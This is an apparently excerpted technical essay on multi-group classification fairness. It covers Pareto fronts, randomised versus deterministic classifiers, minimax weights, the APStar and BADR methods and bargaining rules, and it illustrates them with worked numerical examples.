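| weight on group 1 | results for which the hospital predicts 1 | risk vector |
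|---|---|---|
| above 0.8 | all | (0.22, 0.58) |
| between 2/3 and 0.8 | medium and high | (0.26, 0.42) |
| below 2/3 | high | (0.30, 0.34) |

Suppose the hospital board wants group 2's risk to be at most 0.40 and group 1's to be as low as possible. The best pair of risks lies on the edge between (0.26, 0.42) and (0.30, 0.34). To achieve it, the hospital predicts 1 for every high result, 0 for every low result, and 1 for a medium result with probability 0.75. The risks are then 0.27 and 0.40, and only patients with a medium result get a random prediction. In general, any Pareto-optimal risk vector for k groups can be achieved by a classifier that randomises at no more than k − 1 inputs. This is because minimising one group's risk under caps on the other k − 1 is a linear problem, and it has a solution in which at most k − 1 of the numbers h(x) lie strictly between 0 and 1.

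Starting from the best classifier for group 1, the hospital moves along the front by first switching its prediction for the low result to 0, because that lowers group 2's risk by four times as much as it raises group 1's. It switches the medium result next, where the ratio is two. Liang and colleagues prove that for two groups and any finite set of inputs, one can reach every point on the front by ranking the inputs by this ratio, switching them one at a time, and mixing only neighbouring classifiers in the sequence.

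### A frontier that continues past the Pareto front

After the low and medium results, only the high result is left to switch. Both groups do better with a prediction of 1 there, so switching it raises both risks. The Pareto front therefore ends at (0.30, 0.34), but the fairness-accuracy frontier of Liang and colleagues does not. They call one risk vector better than another if neither group's risk is higher, the gap between the groups is no wider, and at least one of these three quantities is smaller. If the hospital predicts 0 for a randomly chosen tenth of the patients with a high result, the risk vector becomes (0.348, 0.348). Both risks rise, but the gap closes from 0.04 to zero, so (0.30, 0.34) is not better in this sense. The frontier therefore also includes the segment from (0.30, 0.34) to (0.348, 0.348). It stops there because further switching would raise both risks and open a gap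 in the other direction.

The extension appears here because group 1 has the lower risk at both ends of the Pareto front, a case Liang and colleagues call group-skewed. If instead each group has the lower risk at its own best point, Liang and colleagues' frontier is exactly the Pareto front. Going past group 2's best point would then raise group 1's risk by more than group 2's, which widens the gap. The abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2026 states that lowering accuracy for both groups to make them more equal is justified if and only if the inputs are group-skewed.

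They argue only that some people value equality in this way, not that anyone should. They cite an experiment in which 31% of subjects chose a more equal division of money even though another option would have left everyone better off. In one of their two health-care data sets, the best linear classifiers for Black and for White patients had almost the same risk vector, with Black patients worse off under both, so the designer had little left to decide except whether to raise both groups' errors to narrow the gap. In the other, there was almost no trade-off between men and women.

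The weights behind the extension are unusual. Suppose the hospital minimises

0.5 r_1 + 0.5 r_2 + g |r_1 − r_2|,

where g is the penalty on the gap. As long as group 2's risk is higher, this equals (0.5 − g) r_1 + (0.5 + g) r_2. Once g exceeds 0.5, the weight on group 1 is negative, so the hospital counts an error in group 1 as a gain. The solution is (0.30, 0.34) up to g = 0.7 and (0.348, 0.348) above that. At g = 0.7 the weights are −0.2 and 1.2, and the whole segment between the two points ties.

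The point (0.30, 0.34) is strictly better for both groups than every other point on this segment, so it is the only one that nonnegative weights select. If the inputs reveal each patient's group, the extension is horizontal. The worse-off group's risk stays at its minimum while the better-off group's risk rises, and the better-off group's weight is zero. Convexity therefore still gives a supporting line at every point on the fairness-accuracy frontier, but past the Pareto front the better-off group's weight is zero or negative. A sweep over positive weights will miss these points, so a designer who wants them has to include the gap in the objective.

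### Groups as Wald's unknown states

Statisticians worked out the theory of randomised classifiers in the 1940s for a different purpose. Abraham Wald studied how to make decisions from data without knowing which of several possible states of the world produced them. Each decision rule has an expected loss in each state, and Wald did not want to assume that one state was more likely than another. His states correspond closely to groups, and the expected loss in each state corresponds to a group's risk.

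| statistical decision theory | classification with groups |
|---|---|
| possible state of the world | group |
| observed data | features of a case |
| expected loss in each state | risk vector |
| prior probability of a state | weight of a group |
| Bayes rule for a prior | solution of the weighted-sum problem |
| admissible rule | Pareto-optimal classifier |

Group weights differ in meaning from Wald's prior, which gives the probability that each state is the real one. The groups are all real, and the weights describe how much each one counts. The two meanings coincide for someone who must choose the classifier before learning which group they belong to, because each group's weight is then their chance of belonging to it.

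A set of rules is complete if, for every rule outside it, some rule inside it is at least as good in every state and better in one. It is essentially complete if the rule inside only has to be at least as good in every state. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) showed that, under weak conditions, the Bayes rules for all possible priors form an essentially complete class.

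For groups, the exact statement is as follows. Let there be finitely many groups and a nonnegative loss, and let S be the set of risk vectors of all randomised classifiers. Suppose that S is closed from below: if a vector is a limit of vectors in S, and no other such limit is at least as good for every group, then the vector belongs to S. Then

- every Pareto-optimal randomised classifier minimises a weighted sum of the group risks for some nonnegative weights, and
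- for every randomised classifier that is not Pareto-optimal, some Pareto-optimal one dominates it.

The supporting-hyperplane argument proves the first part without the condition on S. The second part guarantees that any classifier that is not a Pareto-optimal solution of a weighted-sum problem can be replaced by one that is, harming no group and helping at least one. A planner therefore needs to consider only those solutions. The second part does need the condition, which fails, for example, for logistic regression on separable data.

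When there are also finitely many inputs and decisions, zero weights are unnecessary. Rougier's lecture notes, *Statistical Decision Theory* (2015), include the theorem that a rule is then admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. The theorem is correct, but in the proof Rougier wrongly concludes that any supporting hyperplane at an admissible point has only positive weights. In the medical example, the weights (1, 0) support S at the Pareto-optimal point (0.22, 0.58). The theorem still holds because S is a polytope, so every Pareto-optimal point also has a supporting hyperplane with only positive weights, such as (0.9, 0.1) in this example.

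### When a deterministic classifier does as well

A continuous feature can replace randomisation. Suppose x is a continuous score and a developer wants to use A for exactly half of each group and C for the rest, without randomising. Consider the intervals of scores that contain exactly half of group 1. The lowest and highest of these intervals together cover everybody once, so if the lowest contains 30% of group 2, the highest contains 70%. Sliding the interval from the bottom to the top changes this share continuously, so some interval in between contains exactly half of each group.

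Lyapunov's theorem, published in 1940, generalises this. A measure assigns a size to each set of inputs, such as the share of a group that falls in it. A measure is atomless if every set of positive size can be split into smaller sets of positive size, which rules out single inputs that carry a positive share. Given a finite number of atomless measures, each set of inputs has a list of sizes, one from each measure. Lyapunov proved that the set of all these lists is closed and convex.

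The theorem is useful for classifiers because it also allows measures to take negative values. If a deterministic classifier predicts 1 on a set of inputs, group a's risk is the group's outcome rate minus the integral of p(x|a)(2p(1|x,a) − 1) over that set. As a function of the set, this integral is an atomless measure if group a's features are continuous. When this holds for every group, the risk vectors of deterministic classifiers already form a closed convex set, so randomising adds no new ones.

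Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Elimination of Randomization in Certain Statistical Decision Procedures and Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, prove the general result that, with finitely many atomless distributions and finitely many decisions, every randomised rule has an equivalent deterministic one. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2005), in *On Dvoretzky–Wald–Wolfowitz theorem on nonrandomized statistical decisions*, extend it to essentially any set of decisions and any measurable loss. The number of distributions, and hence of groups, matters more than the number of decisions. Dvoretzky and colleagues give counterexamples with infinitely many distributions, so without further conditions the theorem does not cover a separate group for every exact age.

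The theorem also requires an unrestricted class of classifiers. If the developer has only A, C and D, a rule that uses A for some scores and C for others is not in the class, even if the scores are continuous. Linear classifiers and neural networks of a fixed size are also restricted classes, and choosing between their members at random can still improve on every deterministic member.

Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, prove a stronger result for two groups and an unrestricted class. If the inputs are distributed smoothly enough, each choice of weights has only one optimal risk vector. The front then has no straight edges, so sweeping the weights finds every Pareto-optimal vector without any ties to break. When some inputs are discrete, they suggest adding a little smooth random noise to each, which brings the attainable set as close as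 one likes to the true one. The noise replaces the coin flip, because two patients with the same medium result get slightly different numbers, and a threshold between those numbers separates them by chance.

With a convex loss, a coin is also unnecessary, because averaging two classifiers' outputs does at least as well for every group as tossing a coin between them. Jensen's inequality guarantees this, since it states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. Under squared error, the gain for a group is λ(1 − λ) times the average squared difference between the two outputs. For the predictions 0.2 and 0.8 in the running example, the gain over a fair coin is 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09. Statisticians use the inequality in the same way to simplify decision rules. Hajek averages a rule over all data sets that share the same sufficient statistic, a summary that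 keeps all the information in the data about the unknown quantity, and shows that the worst-case risk does not rise.

This affects a remedy that *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* proposes for networks whose shared layer is too narrow, which is to choose at random between trained networks and so make the attainable set convex. In the earlier example with three tasks, choosing among the specialised solutions with equal probability gives every task an excess loss of 0.6, which is better than the balanced solution's 0.64. But averaging the three networks' outputs would be at least as good, because the loss is squared error. Choosing at random does have the practical advantage of running only one network per case.

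Averaging predictions does not help under zero-one error. Where A predicts 0 and C predicts 1, the average is 0.5, which is not a possible decision. Using 0.5 as the probability of predicting 1 is the same as tossing a fair coin to choose between A and C. Rounding it to 0 or 1 gives a deterministic rule, but Jensen's inequality does not bound that rule's errors.

### Deciding people's cases by lot

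Rougier sees no reason to disallow randomised rules, since the original rules are all still available as special cases. That is a good argument from the point of view of whoever chooses the rule, but patients may object that like cases should be treated alike and that people are owed an explanation of decisions that affect them. In the medical example, two patients from the same group with the same medium result can get different predictions, and the hospital can give neither of them a reason related to their health.

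Randomisation also causes practical problems. A rejected applicant can reapply and hope for a better draw, and an auditor who reruns the software may get a different result. Liang and colleagues mention a ban on randomisation as an example of a "procedural fairness" requirement that one could impose on how a designer blurs or withholds inputs, and leave its effects to future research. If a developer has only A, D and C, banning randomisation makes D Pareto-optimal again. The developer then needs Chebyshev scalarisation or caps on the group risks to find it.

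An argument for allowing the coin is that D makes three more errors per hundred people in both groups than a fair coin between A and C. But the coin would decide the outcome for many people. A and C have error rates 30 points apart in each group, so they must disagree about at least 30% of its members, and could disagree about as many as 50%. I expect many people would accept three more errors per hundred to avoid leaving that many decisions to chance, but the arithmetic does not settle whether that is the right choice.

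A deterministic rule can be arbitrary too. The hospital does not use the patient's group, so such a rule must make the same prediction for every medium result. Predicting 0 is wrong for 60% of these patients in group 1 and 30% in group 2, while predicting 1 is wrong for 40% and 70%. Either way, one group bears most of the errors, and its members can fairly ask why. A lottery lets the board choose how to divide the errors between the groups.

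People accept lotteries for some purposes, such as allocating school places when a school has more applicants than seats. A randomised classifier is most like such a lottery when it allocates something scarce, such as a limited number of loans. The comparison fits diagnosis less well, because correct diagnoses are not scarce in that sense. A sick patient needs a prediction of 1 and a healthy one needs a prediction of 0, but the hospital cannot tell them apart.

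With an unrestricted class, the hospital can also limit the lottery to patients with a medium result, who make up 20% of each group, or avoid it altogether. To avoid it and still keep group 2's risk below 0.40, the hospital can choose (0.30, 0.34), which gives group 1 three more errors per hundred than the lottery does. This increase shrinks as the inputs become more detailed, because replacing the lottery at one input with a fixed prediction changes a group's risk by at most the share of the group that has that input. That share is tiny if each input describes only a few people.

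A hospital that keeps the lottery can make it reproducible by deriving each draw from the patient's record number with a secret key. Nobody can then redraw to get a better result, and an auditor with the key can check every decision. This does not answer the complaint that the lottery treats patients differently without a medical reason, since a record number has no more to do with a patient's health than a coin flip does. A deterministic rule that sorts patients by an irrelevant continuous feature has the same problem, even though it treats identical inputs identically.

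## Finding the weights for a chosen trade-off

The convexity theorems take a Pareto-optimal classifier as given and show that it has corresponding weights. A developer instead needs weights to find a classifier. They can try many weights, or choose a rule, such as minimizing the worst-off group's risk, and search for weights that satisfy it.

### Even weights, uneven trade-offs

The simplest sweep spaces the weights evenly, which works well in the running example. The risks there are 0.16 + 0.36μ_2² and 0.16 + 0.36μ_1², so the same small change in the weights moves the risk vector only about 1.4 times as far at the ends of the front as in the middle.

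It works badly when one group's risk is much more sensitive to the model than the other's. Suppose a linear rule predicts θx, where the standard deviation of the feature x is five times as large in group 2 as in group 1. The best coefficient is 0 for group 1 and 1 for group 2, and the excess risks are 0.04θ² and (1 − θ)². Minimizing the weighted sum gives θ = μ_2/(0.04μ_1 + μ_2).

| weight on group 2 | θ | excess risk, group 1 | excess risk, group 2 |
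|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.735 | 0.0216 | 0.0701 |
| 0.2 | 0.862 | 0.0297 | 0.0190 |
| 0.3 | 0.915 | 0.0335 | 0.0073 |
| 0.5 | 0.962 | 0.0370 | 0.0015 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0400 | 0 |

Raising the weight on group 2 from 0 to 0.1 covers almost three-quarters of the range of θ, and the other nine steps cover the rest. People choosing among these classifiers would have no option with an excess risk for group 2 between 0.07 and 1. To offer θ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the developer would need weights on group 2 of 0.013, 0.038 and 0.107.

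Evenly spaced weights can select unevenly spaced points on the front. Das and Dennis (1997) explain in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* that a pair of weights fixes the slope of the front at the selected point, not the point's position. Where the front bends sharply, its slope changes a lot over a short distance, so many of the weights select points there. Where the front is nearly straight, a small change in the weights can skip a long stretch. De Weer and colleagues likewise report that evenly spaced weights oversample the strongly curved parts of a front. If the front is completely straight, only one setting of the weights selects all of its points at once, as in an example from *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026).

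*UMOEA/D* (2024) gives a general formula for how unevenly the selected points are spread along the front when each set of weights selects one point and the map from weights to points is smooth and invertible. For two groups, the density of selected points at any place on the front is proportional to the change in weights needed to move the risk vector a small fixed distance.

One remedy is to divide each group's risk by the range it covers on the front, here 0.04 and 1, before sweeping the weights. An even grid of weights on the rescaled risks then gives evenly spaced values of θ. The sweep can still select the same classifiers, because dividing a risk by a constant only changes which weights select each one. However, the developer has to train one model per group to learn the ranges.

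Another remedy is to choose each new set of weights based on the results so far, as *Adaptive Methods for Multiobjective Unit Commitment* (2025) does for scheduling power plants. With two groups, a developer can take two neighbouring risk vectors and use the weights that give both the same weighted sum. For the first two rows of the table, these weights are about 0.977 and 0.023, and they select θ = 0.368, halfway between the two rows' θ values. If the new solution's weighted sum is no lower than the pair's, no weights can select anything new between them, and the search there can stop.

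### How the grid grows

With k groups and weights in steps of 0.1, there are as many settings as ways to divide ten tenths among the groups.

| groups | settings | settings with every weight positive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 66 | 36 |
| 4 | 286 | 84 |
| 8 | 19,448 | 36 |
| 36 | about 3.2 billion | 0 |

With eight groups, all but 36 of the 19,448 settings give at least one group zero weight, so the classifiers they return may be only weakly Pareto-optimal. Finer steps help but require more settings. Han and colleagues tried 10,001 weights for each pair of groups, and the same spacing would require about 50 million for three groups.

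Random weights avoid both problems, because the developer can fix the number of runs in advance and every group almost surely gets some weight. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches* (2024) compares random with systematic weights and finds that each has advantages in different settings. However, uniform random draws rarely favour any group strongly. With eight groups, the chance that a particular group gets more than half the weight is (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128, so a thousand training runs would include only about eight such cases for each group.

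### Minimax duality

If decision-makers can specify the trade-off they want, there are far fewer weights to search. The most studied choice is the minimax classifier, whose weights have a simple description.

A weighted average of the group risks can never exceed the largest of them. For any weights μ, let G(μ) be the lowest weighted sum that any classifier in the class achieves. Then for every classifier h,

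G(μ) ≤ μ_1 r_1(h) + ... + μ_k r_k(h) ≤ the largest of r_1(h), ..., r_k(h).

For any hypothesis class, if v is the worst group risk of a minimax classifier h*, then G(μ) ≤ v for all weights μ.

Now suppose that the upper risk set U is convex. No vector in U has all its entries below v, since otherwise some classifier would have a worst risk below v. The vectors whose entries are all below v also form a convex set, so some hyperplane separates the two sets. As in the supporting-hyperplane argument, we can scale its normal to nonnegative weights μ* that add up to 1. Vectors with all entries below v can have weighted sums arbitrarily close to v, so every vector in U must have a weighted sum of at least v. None of the group risks of h* exceeds v, so its weighted sum is at most v for any weights. Hence G(μ*) = v, h* solves the weighted-sum problem for μ*, and μ* makes the minimised sum as large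 as possible.

Any group with a positive weight in μ* has a risk of exactly v under h*, because if its risk were lower, the weighted sum would fall below v.

In the running example, G(μ) = 0.16 + 0.36μ_1μ_2, which has its maximum of 0.25 at equal weights. Each group has this same risk at p = 0.5. The weights μ* describe the mixture of groups for which the lowest achievable risk is highest. In Wald's theory, this mixture is called a least favourable prior.

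The function G is useful in practice for two reasons. First, it is concave, because it is the minimum of many linear functions of the weights, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. The worst group risk, by contrast, can have local minima that are not global, as Martinez and colleagues warn. Second, each training run gives both a lower bound on v (its weighted sum) and an upper bound (its worst group risk). Without convexity, these bounds may never meet. For example, with the three classifiers A = (0.10, 0.40), D = (0.28, 0.28) and C = (0.40, 0.10), the largest value of G is 0.25, but the minimax risk is 0.28.

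### When the minimax weights include a zero

Suppose the outcome rates are 40% in group 1 and 10% in group 2, and everyone receives the same prediction p. Then

r_1 = 0.24 + (p − 0.4)² and r_2 = 0.09 + (p − 0.1)².

Group 1's risk is lowest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.24. Group 2's risk there is only 0.18, so p = 0.4 is the minimax choice. The minimised weighted sum, G = 0.09 + 0.24μ_1 − 0.09μ_1², increases all the way to μ_1 = 1, so the minimax weights are (1, 0).

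| weight on group 2 | p | r_1 | r_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2625 | 0.1125 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.2409 | 0.1629 |
| 0.01 | 0.397 | 0.240009 | 0.178209 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2400 | 0.1800 |

Positive weights approach p = 0.4 but never reach it, because it is an end of the front. This matters little in practice. The worst risk exceeds the minimax risk by 0.09μ_2², which is 0.0009 for a weight of 0.1, and group 2's risk is 0.0171 lower. Many people would prefer this to the minimax classifier.

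Equal risks would be a much worse target here, because the only prediction that equalises them, p = 0.5, gives both groups a risk of 0.25, which is higher than either group's risk at p = 0.4. Martinez and colleagues prove that, in general, an equal-risk classifier never does better for any group than the minimax one. They suggest that a policymaker who insists on equality should start from the minimax classifier and worsen the predictions of the better-off groups until the risks match, which leaves the worst-off group at its minimax risk.

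### Minimax classifiers that are not Pareto-optimal

If the inputs determine the group and the outcome rates stay the same, the classifier can predict p for group 1 and q for group 2. The worst risk is lowest when p = 0.4 and q is anywhere from 0 to about 0.487, because group 2's risk is at most 0.24 in that range. The pair p = 0.4, q = 0.4 is therefore a minimax classifier with risks (0.24, 0.18), but the pair p = 0.4, q = 0.1 dominates it with risks (0.24, 0.09).

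This contradicts a proposition of Tanji and colleagues, who state that if the group losses are convex, every solution of the minimax problem is Pareto-efficient. Both losses in the example are convex, but the solution with q = 0.4 is not efficient. For any class, minimax classifiers are weakly Pareto-optimal, and Han and colleagues claim only this for methods that minimise the worst group's loss. Martinez and colleagues define their minimax classifier as the best one on the Pareto front, which excludes q = 0.4, but Tanji and colleagues recount that later work dropped that restriction.

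The proposition becomes true if every group's loss is strictly convex, because there is then only one minimax classifier, and any other classifier that dominated it would also be minimax. The penalised losses that Tanji and colleagues use in their experiments meet this condition.

A more general repair is to require that every group's weight be at least some small ε. The largest weighted sum under this restriction is

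(1 − kε) × (the worst group risk) + ε × (the sum of all group risks).

Lowering any group's risk lowers this number, so its minimisers are Pareto-optimal with or without convexity. With ε = 0.01, the solution for separate predictions is p = 0.4, q = 0.1. For a shared prediction it is p = 0.397, the third row of the table above. Tanji and colleagues also discuss a broader problem in which the weights range over a chosen set. This repair corresponds to one choice of set, and their proposition holds for that choice.

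### Searching with APStar

With two groups, a developer can find the minimax weights by bisection, because raising a group's weight never raises its risk. The developer starts with equal weights, trains a classifier, moves weight towards the group with the higher risk, and repeats, halving the step each time. Fourteen training runs locate μ_1 to within 0.0001. If the search converges on weights at which two classifiers tie for the lowest weighted sum, as A and C do at equal weights, the developer has to mix them.

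For more groups, Martinez and colleagues proposed APStar (Approximate Projection onto Star Sets). The algorithm records the lowest worst-group risk found so far. After each training run, it flags every group whose risk is at or above that value, moves a share of the total weight to the flagged groups, and trains again. The share shrinks over the rounds, which prevents large swings. In the simplest setting, the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

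Here are the first rounds for the running example, starting from the weights that pooled training gives when group 1 has 90% of the cases.

| round | weight on group 1 | p | r_1 | r_2 | lowest worst risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.1636 | 0.4516 | 0.4516 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.2689 | 0.2329 | 0.2689 |
| 2 | 0.633 | 0.42 | 0.2084 | 0.3044 | 0.2689 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.515 | 0.2592 | 0.2412 | 0.2592 |
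| 4 | 0.58 | 0.452 | 0.2235 | 0.2811 | 0.2592 |
| 5 | 0.483 | 0.51 | 0.2561 | 0.2441 | 0.2561 |

The weights land alternately above and below 0.5 as they approach it. Duality also provides a stopping test, which the algorithm does not use. The weighted sum in round 5 is 0.2499, so the minimax risk must lie between 0.2499 and 0.2561. A developer who accepts that precision can stop there.

When the outcome rates are 40% and 10%, group 1 is worse off in every round. APStar cuts group 2's weight by some fraction each round, but the weight never reaches zero, so p approaches 0.4 from below.

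The method's name refers to star-shaped sets of weights. Each group has a set of weights under which its risk is below the current record. This set is star-shaped because it contains the straight line from any of its points to the corner where that group has all the weight. Weights that improve the record for every group lie where all these sets overlap. Martinez and colleagues prove these properties, and they prove that the steps shrink towards zero when no improvement occurs. They do not prove that the algorithm reaches the overlap, since it could in principle cycle, and they ask for a proof or a counterexample. In all their simulations it reached the overlap, on average much faster than random sampling or an older method that multiplies the weights of badly served groups.

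APStar was tested in 2020 on intensive-care notes, with eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and outcome. The classifier was a neural network trained on the Brier score, with counts of 10,000 common words as its inputs.

| training | accuracy, all patients | average of the eight groups | worst group | gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 89.5% | 61.9% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
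| balanced sampling | 79.4% | 77.5% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
| APStar | 76.2% | 78.3% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |

Balancing the sample, which requires no search, produced most of the gain for the worst group. APStar added 5.8 points to that gain, with a spread of about two points on each figure, and lowered overall accuracy by another 3.2 points. Three fairness methods from the 2010s left the worst group between 25.1% and 32.0%, though they were designed for other goals. APStar misclassified about 13 more patients in every hundred than ordinary training did. Since it was better at recognising patients who died, the extra errors must be survivors for whom it predicted death. Whether that trade-off is a good one depends on what doctors do with a false alarm, which the minimax rule doesn't take into account. Networks that read whole notes would probably do better for everybody today, but using them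 would still involve a trade-off of this kind.

The same pattern appeared for images of seven kinds of skin lesion, where each diagnosis counted as a group. The worst group's Brier score fell from 1.38 with ordinary training to 0.64 with balanced sampling and 0.56 with minimax weights, while the average over all images rose from 0.31 to 0.41 and 0.49, respectively. The weights made little difference on census data about income. For logistic regression, minimax weights changed men's accuracy from 80.5% to 81.0% and women's from 92.3% to 91.9%, differences about as large as the spread. Men had worse results than women under every method, which suggests that the minimax weights put nearly all the weight on men, as in the example with a zero weight.

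### Tuning the weights to a fairness measure

Many organisations have no particular interest in the minimax rule but must meet a specific fairness measure, such as demographic parity, which requires equal average predictions across groups. The standard approach adds a penalty for unfairness to the training loss. In the employment samples of Tanji and colleagues, this produced classifiers that were not on the Pareto front.

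In the two-prediction example, suppose the developer gives the groups equal weight and adds λ(p − q)² to bring the predictions together. With λ = 0.5, the solution is p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, and the risks are 0.25 and 0.10. Without the penalty, they are 0.24 and 0.09. Any positive λ raises both groups' risks, because the front here is a single point.

Tanji and colleagues propose BADR (Bilevel Adaptive Rescalarisation), which uses the fairness measure to choose the weights and keeps it out of the training loss. The lower level minimises the weighted sum of group risks for given weights, and the upper level searches for the weights whose solution scores best on the fairness measure. If that measure is the largest group risk, this is the minimax problem.

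Improving the weights requires knowing how the trained model would respond to a change in them. If the model has a single parameter, giving a group slightly more weight moves the parameter at a rate equal to minus the slope of that group's risk divided by the curvature of the weighted sum. In the running example, shifting weight from group 1 to group 2 therefore raises p at a rate of 0.6, in agreement with the formula p = 0.2μ_1 + 0.8μ_2. With many parameters, the division requires solving a large system of equations. BADR avoids solving it exactly by slightly improving the model, an approximate solution of the system, and the weights at each step. It then adjusts the weights so that they stay nonnegative and add up to 1.

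Tanji and colleagues prove that this process approaches a point where no small change in the weights helps, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps. The proof requires strongly convex losses, which rules out neural networks. It also doesn't guarantee the best weights, because a fairness measure can rise and fall along the front. Their plots for two and three groups show several local minima. Maximising G for the minimax classifier avoids this problem.

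On commuting data with up to 36 groups (two age bands, nine racial categories and two sexes), a standard solver adjusted the weights, and its running time hardly increased once there were more than ten groups. With 36 groups, a grid search in steps of 0.1 would need 3.2 billion runs. The solver ran out of memory at 25,000 cases on a laptop, but the stochastic version of BADR, which uses small batches of data, could handle more.

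The main comparison covers 102 classification data sets and 40 regression runs, with men and women as the groups. The fairness measure is individual fairness for the classification models and demographic parity for the regression models. Individual fairness means that similar people in different groups get similar predictions. All figures are for unseen data, and lower is better except for accuracy.

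| choice of weights | unfairness, classification | accuracy | unfairness, regression | typical error, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADR | 0.295 | 76.3% | 0.867 | 2.56 |
| one group only, whichever is fairer | 0.318 | 75.9% | 1.024 | 2.68 |
| minimax | 0.337 | 76.3% | 1.073 | 2.53 |
| uniform | 0.343 | 76.4% | 1.097 | 2.51 |
| balanced | 0.347 | 76.3% | 1.094 | 2.52 |

BADR lowered unfairness by 14% in classification and 21% in regression compared with uniform weights, with almost no loss of accuracy. It should do better on the training data, where it optimises the unfairness measure directly, but its advantage also carried over to new cases. The table does not include a fairness penalty, so it does not show whether BADR can match the fairness that a penalty achieves by leaving the Pareto front.

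In the two-prediction example, BADR leaves the predictions 0.3 apart because the front contains only p = 0.4, q = 0.1, while the penalty with λ = 0.5 narrows the gap to 0.1. People who value equal predictions for their own sake may accept slightly higher risks for both groups to get them. BADR suits people who see the measure as a way to choose among efficient classifiers.

### Choosing the weights by bargaining

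Han and colleagues treat the groups as parties that must agree on one predictor. If they fail to agree, everyone gets a baseline predictor h_0, such as the overall average outcome. A group's relative improvement is the share of its possible gain that it actually receives:

(r_a(h_0) − r_a(h)) / (r_a(h_0) − lowest possible r_a).

The proposed rule chooses the predictor that makes the smallest relative improvement across groups as large as possible. For two groups, this is the bargaining solution that Kalai and Smorodinsky published in 1975.

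One minus the relative improvement is the group's excess risk divided by its possible gain. The rule therefore minimises the largest weighted excess risk. This is Chebyshev scalarisation, with each group's weight inversely proportional to its possible gain. Under convexity, minimax duality then gives weights for an ordinary weighted sum.

Take a linear rule θx with excess risks (θ − 1)² for group 1 and (θ − 4)² for group 2, and the baseline θ = 0. The possible gains are 1 and 16. Different bargaining rules pick different points on the same front:

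| rule | θ | weights | relative improvement, group 1 | relative improvement, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximise the smaller gain | 1 | (1, 0) | 100% | 44% |
| maximise the product of the gains (Nash) | 1.29 | (0.90, 0.10) | 92% | 54% |
| maximise the smaller relative improvement | 1.6 | (0.8, 0.2) | 64% | 64% |
| minimise the larger excess risk | 2.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | −125% | 86% |

The last rule leaves group 1 worse off than the baseline. Maximin relative improvement cannot do that if the baseline belongs to the class, because the baseline gives every group a relative improvement of zero. Han and colleagues found the same contrast when predicting income from age alone, using survey data on full-time workers in North Dakota. The possible gain from using age was roughly ten times as large for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the larger excess risk gave white workers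 a relative improvement of −74% and non-white workers 82%, while maximin relative improvement gave both 57%. Across 400 combinations of state, feature and pair of groups, the two groups' possible gains differed by more than a factor of two in 26% of cases.

With two groups, the rule gives both groups positive weight whenever no single predictor is best for both. If all the weight were on group 1, the lowest weighted excess risk would be zero, since the best predictor for group 1 has no excess risk on that group. By duality, this lowest value equals the larger of the chosen predictor's two weighted excess risks, which is positive because no predictor is best for both groups. The same argument rules out putting all the weight on group 2, so both weights are positive and the chosen predictor is Pareto-optimal.

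The same problem can return with a third group. Suppose group 3 has its own inputs, so its predictions don't affect the other groups. Groups 1 and 2 remain at 64%, and the rule allows any relative improvement from 64% to 100% for group 3. Han and colleagues therefore extend the rule to maximise the smallest relative improvement first, then the second smallest, and so on. They leave open how to compute this efficiently for many groups.

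The case for the rule is that, for two groups, it is the only one that satisfies four axioms: it always picks a Pareto-optimal point, treats the groups symmetrically, ignores changes in the units of a group's loss, and never harms a group when the class grows in a way that leaves the baseline and the other group's best risk unchanged. The axiom about units is the most contestable. It makes sense when the groups' losses are not comparable, but an error in predicted income means much the same for any worker. In North Dakota, the move from −74% to 57% for white workers is worth about 1.3 times their possible gain, and the move from 82% to 57% costs non-white workers about 2.5 times that amount. Someone who gives the two groups' average errors equal weight would therefore prefer the original outcome of −74% and 82%, which the rule was designed to prevent.

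The result also depends on the baseline. If the firm in the example with θ already uses θ = 0.5 and takes that as the baseline instead of 0, group 1 has less to gain from an agreement. The rule then gives θ = 1.375 instead of 1.6, and group 2's weight falls from 0.2 to 0.125.

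## What survives when the risks are estimated from data

The examples so far used the true outcome rates, such as 20% in group 1 and 80% in group 2. A developer has only a sample, so training minimises a weighted sum of training risks, the average losses over each group's sampled cases. The convexity theorems still apply, because an average of convex losses is convex whichever cases are sampled. If the losses are convex, every classifier that is Pareto-optimal for the training risks therefore minimises some weighted sum of them. But it may not be Pareto-optimal for the true risks, or it may balance the groups differently from how the developer intended.

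### The training front and the true front

Suppose the running example has 900 cases from group 1 and 100 from group 2. Group 1's sample has an outcome rate of exactly 20%, but group 2's has a rate of 76% instead of 80%, a gap of one standard deviation for a sample of that size. Group 2's training risk is then lowest at p = 0.76, so the training front runs from 0.2 to 0.76. Predictions above 0.76 and up to 0.8 are on the true front, but no weighted sum of the training risks has its minimum there. If group 2's sample rate were 84%, the training front would run to 0.84, and its predictions above 0.8 would have higher true risk for both groups than 0.8 does.

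The prediction that minimises the weighted sum of training risks is the weighted average of the two sample rates. The last two columns show how much the true risks change from those of the intended prediction.

| weight on group 2 | intended p | selected p | change in r_1 | change in r_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.256 | −0.0005 | +0.0043 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.480 | −0.0116 | +0.0124 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.704 | −0.0376 | +0.0056 |

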